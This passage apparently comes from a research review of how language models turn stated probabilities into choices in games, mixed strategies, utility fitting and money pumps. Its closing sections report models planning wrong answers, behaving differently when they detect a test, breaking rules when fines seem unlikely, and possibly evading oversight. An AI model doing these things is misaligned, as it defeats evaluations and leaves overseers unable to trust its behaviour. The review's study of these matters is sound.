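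That figure overstates the problem because it counts games with even a tiny gain. The main comparison used the model's probabilities for each action, so a model that gave the right action a 99% probability would still have a little to gain. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. If every game had the same amount at stake, that would correspond to choosing the better action 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Best responses to its internal beliefs would have given it 96% of the remaining improvement. Llama's estimates were therefore good enough for nearly perfect play, and it lost most of its points when turning them into actions.

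The conclusion didn't change when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action, or when they used verbal beliefs. The result for verbal beliefs matters because it doesn't depend on what the probes measure.

Part of the problem was that Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often gave the best response a probability above 90% when that response was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was towards the letter rather than the first option.

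The researchers also tried to change the models' beliefs directly, by adding the probe's weights to their internal activity. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models may make poor use of an accurate belief, or the probe may capture only part of what determines their choices. The researchers don't settle which explanation is right, but they found that the information was still readable in the late layers where the action takes shape.

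### Beliefs written into the prompt

In the test closest to using stated odds, Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's internal belief into its prompt. In the two-action games, this gave the model numerical probabilities for the opponent's actions, so it only had to compare two averages. Suppose A yields 6 if the opponent chooses A and 2 otherwise, while B yields 3 if the opponent chooses A and 5 otherwise. If the prompt gives the opponent a 70% chance of choosing A, then A yields 4.8 on average and B yields 3.6.

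The written beliefs changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't reliably raise payoffs. In the two-action games, best responses to the same beliefs would nearly always have earned more. So the models responded to the numbers but didn't use them correctly, a mistake that a test for a monotone response could miss. Writing out the belief did weaken the preference for the letter A.

More information in the prompt didn't always help either. Llama chose the best response in 94% of games when the prompt gave only the payoffs for two possible types of opponent, but less often when the prompt also stated how often each type chose each action. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers may mislead the model, though the games also differed in other ways.

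These results come from older models that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.4 mini, also without reasoning, did much better. Best responses to its verbal beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. In GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, reasoning mostly removed the preference for particular letters.

### Actions and stated beliefs

When a model reasons in writing, its stated belief and its action appear in the same reply, so an experimenter can check whether the action fits the belief. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B.

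In one of their four games, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that number of points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's earns 24 extra points, and one whose number is exactly 1 below earns 8. A naive player chooses 70. A player who expects the opponent to choose 70 should choose 68 and earn 92, a player who expects 68 should choose 66, and so on. The prompts described opponents who reasoned from zero to nine steps ahead. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's written explanation and recorded which number the player expected the opponent to choose, without seeing the player's own choice.

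With a described opponent, the models' actions almost always fitted their stated expectations. Sonnet 4.6 made the most mistakes. It chose the correct number in this game only 49% of the time but was within one step of it 99% of the time. Its individual best responses were right, but it usually stopped one step too early when the opponent reasoned more than a few steps ahead, so it acted correctly on a wrong belief. The agreement between actions and expectations is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Sarkar couldn't include replies whose reasoning was too unclear to match to a number of steps.

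In another version, the prompt didn't describe the opponent, but the models could look up 30 of its past moves, some of them random. Here the models' actions sometimes didn't match their beliefs. The clearest case was an opponent that usually chose 52. The models identified this almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, when Zhang and Sarkar count 50 as the correct answer.

The payoffs suggest that 70 was the better choice. It always earns exactly 70, so it is the safe action. Choosing 50 is risky because it earns 74 if the opponent chooses 52 but almost always only 50 otherwise. The threshold for the chance that the opponent chooses something else is

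(74 − 70)/(74 − 50) = 1/6, or about 17%.

Under the formula that generated the past moves, that chance was about 24%, so choosing 50 earned 68.3 on average. Against an opponent who usually chose 54, the chance of another move was about 16%, below the threshold of 25%, so the risky answer, 52, was better, and the models generally chose it. The apparent failure to act on a belief matches what a calibrated agent would have done in both cases, although two cases can't establish calibration.

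The same scoring problem affects an auction in which both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12 points. The models made the expected bid in 10% to 18% of trials, but were within one step of it in 78% to 90%. Zhang and Sarkar expect a bid of 4 against an opponent who usually bids 3, but a bid of 5 earns about 0.9 points more on average because the opponent sometimes bids higher.

Small models without this kind of reasoning did worse in the card and dice games that Kingston and colleagues also used for their relabelling tests. Qwen2.5-14B's actions matched the best response to its stated beliefs only 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral-Nemo's only 17 points more often. OLMo-2-13B's actions matched slightly less often than chance. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the prompt about beliefs told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, while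 the separate prompt for actions didn't describe the opponent.

A stated belief can also leave out information that the model uses when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this, in which the model states a probability in one conversation and acts in another. If the stated probability reflects everything relevant that the model knows, also knowing its action shouldn't help to predict the truth. Suppose an agent gives two groups of sellers the same 10% chance of fraud but buys only from the first group. If the second group turns out to contain more frauds, the agent's choices reflected information missing from its stated probabilities.

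A good action also does not prove that the belief behind it was good. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model playing against a random opponent identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time. Defecting was best against that opponent, and the model tended to defect anyway when it was unsure. In the 9/8/1 stag hunt, an agent that always hunts the hare would likewise look sensible at any stated risk above 12.5%.

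### Why some games require a mixed strategy

An agent never needs to randomise in the stag hunt with stated odds. Its choice doesn't affect whether the partner is an adversary, so one action is best at every stated probability except the threshold. Randomising becomes useful when an opponent can predict the agent's choice and exploit it.

An agent that audits suppliers is in this position. With the gain of 10 and the loss of 40 from the earlier audit example, a supplier is deterred from cheating when the probability of an audit is above 20%. The agent can therefore audit slightly more than a fifth of deliveries instead of all of them, but only if the supplier can't predict which ones. If it audits every fifth delivery, the supplier can cheat on the other four.

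In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster used a version of matching pennies to test whether models can randomise. The row player wants the two choices to match, and the column player wants them to differ. The table shows the prizes in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let t be the chance that the row player chooses Top. The column player then earns 10t + 20(1 − t) on average from Left and 20t + 10(1 − t) from Right. These are equal only when t is 1/2. The $80 prize doesn't appear in this calculation, so the row player should choose Top half the time however large that prize is.

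The prize instead changes how often the column player should choose Left. If ℓ is the chance of Left, the row player earns on average 80ℓ + 10(1 − ℓ) from Top and 10ℓ + 20(1 − ℓ) from Bottom, which are equal when ℓ is 1/8. With a top prize of $20 or $40 instead of $80, the column player should choose Left 1/2 or 1/4 of the time, respectively.

Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with reasoning on. Multiplying all the prizes by 10 or 100 had no systematic effect. At the highest relative prize, the six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, people did so 96% of the time.

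This departs from equilibrium, but it isn't always a mistake. Top is the best response whenever the column player chooses Left more than 12.5% of the time. Haiku chose Left in 16.7% of its replies as the column player, so against another Haiku, Top would earn $21.70 on average and Bottom $18.30. Gemini chose Top 98.9% of the time, but it never chose Left as the column player at this prize, so against another Gemini, Top would earn $10 and Bottom $20.

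Foster read 20 of Gemini's replies. As the row player, it usually argued that its opponent would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As the column player, it chose Right, arguing that the row player would go for the big prize. Each action fits the belief behind it, but a player who expected others to reason like Gemini couldn't hold both beliefs.

In all 28 of the Gemma and Qwen replies that Foster read, the model calculated the right equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This is hard to fault in a single reply, which can contain only one choice, but it becomes a problem when many copies of the model, or one agent over many days, all make the same choice.

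*Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different task, where a model had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to one of two places. In all 100 runs, the model correctly calculated that it should choose the first place 40% of the time, but all five models tested chose it close to 0% of the time.

### Nine prescribed probabilities

Foster removed the opponent and the prizes to test only whether models can carry out a mixed strategy. He told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100, and asked each question in a new conversation. The table shows how often two of the models, with reasoning on, chose the letter whose probability was given. In the columns marked "tool", the models could ask for a random number.

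| Prescribed | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, tool | Gemma 4 | Gemma 4, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 24% |
| 33% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% | 50% | 70% | 49% |
| 67% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 66% |
| 75% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 74% |
| 90% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Without the tool, both models always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Gemini and Qwen did too, and Luna and Nemotron almost always did. If these models treated audits the same way, an agent told to audit each delivery with 25% probability would audit almost none.

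Reasoning made some of the models worse. Qwen's average error was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Its immediate answers were a rough mixture because they were sampled from two letters that both had some probability, whereas reasoning led it to settle on one letter before answering. Immediate answers weren't reliable either. Nemotron chose the named letter 56% of the time when it should have chosen it 1% of the time.

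A higher temperature doesn't correct the proportions. In the matching-pennies game, it pushed the shares in immediate answers towards one half, whatever the right proportion was. When Gemma was the column player at the highest prize, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased how often it chose Left from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%.

### Past choices and a random-number tool

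An agent might randomise better if it could see its earlier choices. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same instruction, with a list of what it had already chosen. When the prescribed probability was 50%, five of the six models came close to an even split, but they switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin flips would produce only about 12 such sequences out of 48.

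At a prescribed probability of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, whereas chance would again produce about 12 such sequences. Qwen also filled quotas, while the other four models mostly kept choosing the more likely letter. Filling a quota brings the overall share closer to the prescribed probability than always choosing the same letter does, but an opponent who can see the earlier choices can often predict the next one.

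The random-number tool worked much better. It returned a number between 0 and 1, and the model could, for example, choose the named letter if the number was below the prescribed probability. The models used the tool in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Even perfect randomising would produce an error of about 1 to 3 points with this many replies.

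In matching pennies, the prompt offered the tool without specifying what probabilities to use, and some models did not use the tool. The table gives the row player's choices at the highest prize.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, tool offered | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 97.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
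| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1.5% |

Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at the lowest prize, when the two actions looked equally good, but hardly ever used it when Top offered more. It could carry out a mixed strategy when the prompt prescribed one, so its problem in the game was failing to decide to randomise.

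To measure how much an opponent could exploit this, Foster calculated what the opponent would earn by studying half of a model's replies and playing against the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium. With it, the gain fell to between 4% and 14% for four of the models and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna. A developer who knows the right proportions can avoid most of the problem by stating them in the prompt and supplying the tool.

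*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it, by letting the system generate random moves for the models. Weaker models played predictably regardless of the prompt. Stronger ones randomised more, especially when the prompt included the fact that random play was the equilibrium. They stopped randomising against weaker opponents, which makes sense if those opponents are predictable enough to exploit.

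### A share of 50% without mixing

When the row player's top prize in Foster's game is $20, its lowest value, both players should choose each action half the time. With reasoning on and no tool, all six models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and the others did so at least 96% of the time. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so each model chose Top in 49% to 50% of replies, close to the equilibrium rate, even though the models hardly randomised.

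Order effects also averaged out elsewhere, though less neatly. When told to choose a letter with a probability of 50%, Gemini chose it 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when the letter came first and 67% when it came second. As the column player at the highest prize, Nemotron chose Left 47% of the time because it nearly always took whichever option came first.

A model that favours the first option listed can produce a misleading response curve. Suppose a model playing the 9/8/1 stag hunt always hunts the stag when the stated chance of an adversary is 10% or less and always hunts the hare when it is 15% or more. In between, the expected payoffs are close and it takes the first option listed. It therefore switches abruptly just above 10% if the prompt lists the hare first, and just below 15% if it lists the stag first. Averaged over both orders, its share of stag falls from 100%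 to 50% to 0%, so it looks like a slightly noisy agent that switches at the 12.5% threshold. A developer who always uses the same prompt will see only one of the two switches.

Comparing replies to the same prompt shows whether a model randomises each time or has a fixed answer to each version of the prompt. With fixed answers, two replies to the same version always agree. If the model instead chooses the stag with probability s each time, two independent replies agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is 50% when s is one half. For the row player at the lowest prize, replies to the same prompt agreed 94% to 100% of the time without the tool and about 50% of the time with it.

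The same check works for other shares. At a 25% chance of an adversary, a 75% share of stag choices would fit the posterior sampling that Kang describes, in which the agent responds to one imagined partner at a time. Under posterior sampling, two replies to the same prompt should agree about 63% of the time. If they always agree, the 75% only means that three quarters of the prompt versions lead the model to choose stag.

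## What incoherence means for predicting an agent

A sceptic might argue that expected utility theory can't predict what language models will do, because it can predict only agents that respond coherently, and language models sometimes respond incoherently.

The second premise is true only of particular models in particular games. In the similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose and then fell, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B each switched once, at a point that moved with the payoffs. But DeepSeek and Gemma did much worse in the public goods game. The argument therefore applies only where a model is incoherent, which a developer may not know in advance.

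The first premise is too strong. Expected utility theory can still give rough predictions for an agent that is roughly coherent, and other methods may work where the theory fails.

### What one switching point predicts

Suppose an agent without noise hunts the stag in the 9/8/1 game when the stated chance of an adversary is 5% or 10%, and the hare when it is 25%. If the agent is coherent, we can predict without testing that it will also hunt the stag at 2% and the hare at 60%. Only its choices between 10% and 25% remain unknown. If the agent's choices between gambles show that it uses stated odds correctly and isn't risk seeking, its switching point can't be above 12.5%, so it should hunt the hare at 15% too.

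A noisy agent takes a little more work. Say that it hunts the stag in 82% of runs at 5%, 62% at 10% and 8% at 25%, and that the developer has not tested 15%. The formula for noisy choice fits all three shares if the agent is risk neutral and β is 2.5. At 15%, hunting the stag yields 0.2 points less than hunting the hare, so the formula predicts a share of

1/(1 + e^(2.5 × 0.2)) = 38%.

With 100 runs at each of the three measured probabilities, sampling error would make this prediction uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The prediction is much vaguer if the developer can assume less about the agent:

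| Assumption about the agent | Predicted share of stag at 15% |
|---|---|
| It follows the formula for noisy choice | 38% |
| Its response is monotone | Between 8% and 62% |
| None | Anything from 0 to 100% |

A coherent agent also needs far fewer tests. If its choices have no noise, a developer can find its switching point to within one percentage point in seven tests, by testing 50%, then 25% or 75%, and continuing to halve the range. An agent that may switch back and forth needs 101 tests, one at each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, for each new set of payoffs.

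A developer who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only up to a similarity score of 80%, and assumed that cooperation would not fall as the score rose, would have predicted at least 70% cooperation at higher scores. Cooperation fell to zero at those scores.

### Predicting imperfect choosers

Incoherent behaviour can still be predictable. Haiku's cooperation fell at very high scores in one version of the game and again in a second, so anyone who had seen the first drop could have predicted the other. In the preference-reversal experiment, no single utility function fits the models' reversals, but most went in the same direction, so that direction is easy to forecast.

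*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. Its forecasting method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per model. In scenarios not used for calibration, its forecasts had an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70. The abstract of an earlier workshop version gave only the best figure.

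R² compares a method's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average. A score of 0 means the method does no better than that forecaster, and 1 means it makes no errors. At an R² of 0.51, the method removes about half of the squared error, but the typical error shrinks by only 30%, because √(1 − 0.51) is 0.7. If a model's cooperation rate typically differs from its average by 30 percentage points across scenarios, the forecasts will typically miss by 21 points, or by 16 when R² is 0.70. Forecasts with errors this large can separate scenarios where a model mostly cooperates from those where it mostly doesn't, but they are far too rough to tell whether an agent will stop trusting its partner at a 10% or a 15% chance of an adversary.

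The figure also doesn't rule out rare mistakes, since one disastrous error in a thousand scenarios would hardly change R². It may not hold for tasks unlike the scenarios in the study. It also doesn't show how well the method predicts incoherent agents in particular, because a method can score 0.51 on behaviour that is partly coherent. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families, so a developer would have to calibrate each model separately.

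Another approach is to model an agent's mistakes along with its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted a utility function to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. The function has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Further parameters allow for a model that sometimes looks only one round ahead, tends to repeat its last action or occasionally chooses at random. Together, the function and these parameters predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning, and a fit from one game had some predictive value in the others.

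Preferences measured outside the games poorly predicted how the models played them. The researchers also gave the models fifteen tests, ten established and five designed for the study, with tasks such as dividing money between themselves and another person. In those tests, the models valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own, but in all three games they gave it almost no weight. A developer relying on the tests would have expected a far more generous agent. The prompts specified exactly how the partner would behave, so the study doesn't show how the models would respond to a stated chance that the partner was an adversary.

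Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closer to stated odds, although the odds were about a disease. Four models read patients' details and decided whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model choosing between diagnosing it and ruling it out should diagnose it when it puts the probability of disease above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The researchers asked each model for that probability separately and worked out which relative penalties best explained its decisions.

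Those costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions. When the prompt stated the correct probability, they accounted for 90% to 99%. Stating the probability therefore made the models much more coherent, but it also changed the costs their decisions implied. Some models nearly always deferred in some tasks when the prompt gave no probability, and made more diagnoses when it did.

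This second effect made one kind of prediction fail. The researchers calculated how much each model's decisions should improve if the stated probability corrected its belief and changed nothing else. The predicted and actual improvements had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). A response curve measured with stated odds may therefore be of little use for predicting how the same agent acts when it has to estimate the odds itself.

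Asking the models didn't help either. The relative costs that they reported accounted for only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

### Money pumps

Some researchers expect incoherence to disappear as agents become more capable, because others can exploit an incoherent agent. The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent holding what it started with, but with less money.

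A response curve that rises and then falls can provide one. Suppose an agent in the 9/8/1 game prefers a sure 8 to the stag at a 5% risk, but prefers the stag at a 10% risk to a sure 8. Like anyone who wants more points, it also prefers the stag at 5% to the stag at 10%. It starts with the 5% gamble, and a trader charges 0.1 points for each swap:

| Trade | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Total paid |
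|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stag at 5% | Sure 8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Sure 8 | Stag at 10% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Stag at 10% | Stag at 5% | 0.3 |

If the agent values each gamble it prefers at least 0.1 points more than the one it gives up, it accepts every trade. It then holds its original gamble with 0.3 fewer points, and the trader can start again.

An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. It foresees that it would accept the third trade, so the second would lead back to the 5% gamble with less money. It therefore stops at the sure 8. But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version that works on agents with foresight. In this game, the trader would first offer to let the agent keep the 5% gamble for a fee of 0.1. If the agent refuses, the trader offers the 10% gamble, and if the agent refuses that too, the sure 8. An agent that refuses all three keeps the 5%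 gamble for free.

The agent works backwards from the last step, where it would take the sure 8 over the 5% gamble. At the second step, it would therefore be choosing between the 10% gamble and the sure 8, and would take the gamble. So at the first step, it pays 0.1 for the 5% gamble rather than end up with the 10% gamble.

Some badly calibrated agents are not vulnerable to this money pump. For example, an agent that hunts the stag whenever the risk is below 50%, whatever the payoffs, gives up a lot of points on average. But its choices in this game don't form a cycle, so a trader can't lead it through a series of trades that ends where it began.

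The broader argument starts from the claim that an agent risks avoidable losses unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Capable agents will avoid such losses, the argument continues, and will therefore maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from the four axioms that Tak and colleagues tested, and it doesn't mention avoidable losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

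Thornley concentrates on completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but it might well not.

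A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. The owner has no preference against either swap but would end up with the original egg and one dollar less. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has given up the egg and the dollar refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. The policy never requires the owner to act against a preference.

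Gustafsson rejects solutions of this kind, arguing that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get. On this view, an egg and a dollar that are no longer on offer shouldn't affect the choice, but under Thornley's policy they do. The dispute is therefore largely about whether rational agents may take account of options they have given up. Even if Gustafsson is right, training may not produce agents that are rational in this sense.

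Thornley's policy doesn't help the agent in the stag-hunt cycle, because it assumes that strict preferences aren't cyclic. But an agent may take the hare at 5% and the stag at 10% without strictly preferring either. It may have a gap between the sure 8 and both gambles, meaning that it neither has a preference nor is indifferent, and choose arbitrarily. An experimenter could test for this by raising the safe payoff from 8 to 8.1. An indifferent agent would then always take the safe payoff, while an agent with a gap might still choose either option. An agent with a gap needn't lose anything to a trader, but its choices inside the gap would be just as hard to predict.

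### Utilities in language models

Experiments can test whether models become more coherent as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut them down. They asked each question 20 times, half with the options in reverse order, and then fitted a utility to every outcome.

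The largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs of outcomes the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. Both measures improved with model size.

This is good evidence of a consistent ranking, but a ranking isn't enough to predict a switching point. Everyone who likes points ranks 9 above 8 and 8 above 1, but their switching points could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on how far apart their utilities for those scores are. A more relevant test used lotteries with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for that lottery equals the average of its utilities for the two prizes. The gap between the lottery's utility and that average was smaller in models that scored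 higher on a general knowledge test. But the models had to answer with one letter, and none of the lotteries depended on another player.

In a later study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on their choice. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The trend towards expected-value maximisation in gambles is consistent with this.

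Mazeika and colleagues found that models implicitly valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with two rating scales. The scores formed a hierarchy on the scale without a neutral option, but were much more uniform on the scale with one. Forcing a choice may therefore have made models with slight or no leanings appear to have firm preferences.

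Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accepted the rankings and tested whether they affect what models do. They first reproduced the main result in seven newer models, where fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Half of the entries were for outcomes the model had ranked high, and half were for outcomes it had ranked low.

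Judges who didn't know about the outcomes preferred the entry with the better prize 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could try harder, since entries written after an appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. A developer therefore can't infer from a coherent ranking that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest. This doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless, because a model may do its best whatever the prize, as a conscientious employee would.

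Numerical judgements seem less coherent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. An agent that relies on such estimates to act for a user may therefore be incoherent even if its own choices are coherent.

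### From the test to the deployed agent

A coherent response in a test is useful only if the agent responds the same way at work. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* warns that choices between lotteries may not predict riskier behaviour by agents, such as cheating on a task to get a higher score. It adds that a model may be right to adapt its caution to the situation, but that the more it adapts, the less a benchmark reveals about how it will behave in new situations. The steepness of the response is a particular worry, since it didn't carry over between the drone, patient and investment scenarios.

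Experiments also seldom test very small chances of very large losses. If an adversary in the stag hunt costs the agent 991 points instead of leaving it with 1, the threshold falls to

p* = (9 − 8)/(9 + 991) = 0.1%.

At a stated risk of 1%, hunting the stag would then yield −1 point on average, compared with 8 for the hare. An agent that treats risks of 1% or less as zero would still hunt the stag. The same agent would look calibrated in the original game, where hunting the stag is correct at every risk below 12.5%.

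A model may also not believe the odds in its prompt. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that the stated probability p is false, in which case it puts the chance of an adversary at r. The probability it acts on is then

(1 − q)p + qr.

If q is 20% and r is 30%, a stated 5% counts as 10% and a stated 10% counts as 14%. A risk-neutral model would switch at a stated 8.1% instead of 12.5%. Its curve would still be monotone, and a test with only one set of payoffs couldn't distinguish its disbelief from risk aversion.

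The bigger problem is that q may differ between the test and real use. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a test with no real adversary. Its r is then 0, and it switches at a stated probability of 25%. If it is certain that its work is real and believes the prompt, it switches at 12.5%. A developer who measured the 25% threshold would expect the agent to take risks that it won't take. If the model distrusts real users more than experimenters, the error could go either way.

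Models sometimes recognise tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) quotes reasoning in which Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers about biology, noted that the situation seemed like a test of ethical behaviour, and then submitted the correct answers. In the study of stated audits, telling Claude Sonnet 4 that it was in an evaluation reduced its harmful behaviour about as much as telling it that an audit was highly likely.

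The same paper gives an example of how much this matters. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. It initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would have an independent 1% chance of writing insecure code in each task. If the assistant passes every test, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can recognise tests can pass all of them, in which case the chance is still 50%.

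The assumption of independence also matters after the tests. If the assistant has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 10,000 tasks, it will fail about 100 times, and more than 200 failures are practically impossible. But suppose the failures have a common cause, such as a phrase that every copy of the model misreads, and there is a 1% chance that this phrase appears in all the prompts. The average is still 100 failures, but now there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 tasks fail and a 99% chance that none do. For example, 10,000 shopping agents that misjudge an "unlikely" risk in the same way might all buy from the same fraudulent seller.

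Using models from several companies would help only if their biases differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more alike, and suggest that overlapping training data explains this. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that the typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for types of job. Cooperation seems to vary more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that it differs between providers and between generations of models, and offers its 38 games as a way to track such changes when new models come out. A developer who replaces a model with its successor may therefore have to measure the response curve again.

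### Coherent agents and harmful risks

A coherent agent takes a harmful risk whenever its payoffs and the odds favour doing so. In the audit example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, it will break the rule every time the stated chance of an audit is 10%. An incoherent agent might break it less often.

The risk an agent will accept depends on whose losses its payoffs include. Suppose that in the 9/8/1 game, one of the user's customers also loses 20 points whenever the agent hunts the stag and meets an adversary. At a 10% risk, an agent that counts only its own points hunts the stag and gains an average of 0.2 points, while the customer loses an average of 2. If the agent counted the customer's loss as its own, the bad payoff would be −19 and the threshold would fall to 1/28, or 3.6%. Both agents are coherent, and a developer could predict both equally well.

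*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* points out that a model willing to take risks may evade oversight if it stands to gain enough. It also found that many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated scenarios as purely numerical and paid surprisingly little attention to legal and moral constraints. Stating odds and penalties may encourage models to do this. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash broke the environmental rule much more often once the prompt mentioned an unlikely fine no larger than the saving. An agent that cares only about cost would break the rule every time in that situation.
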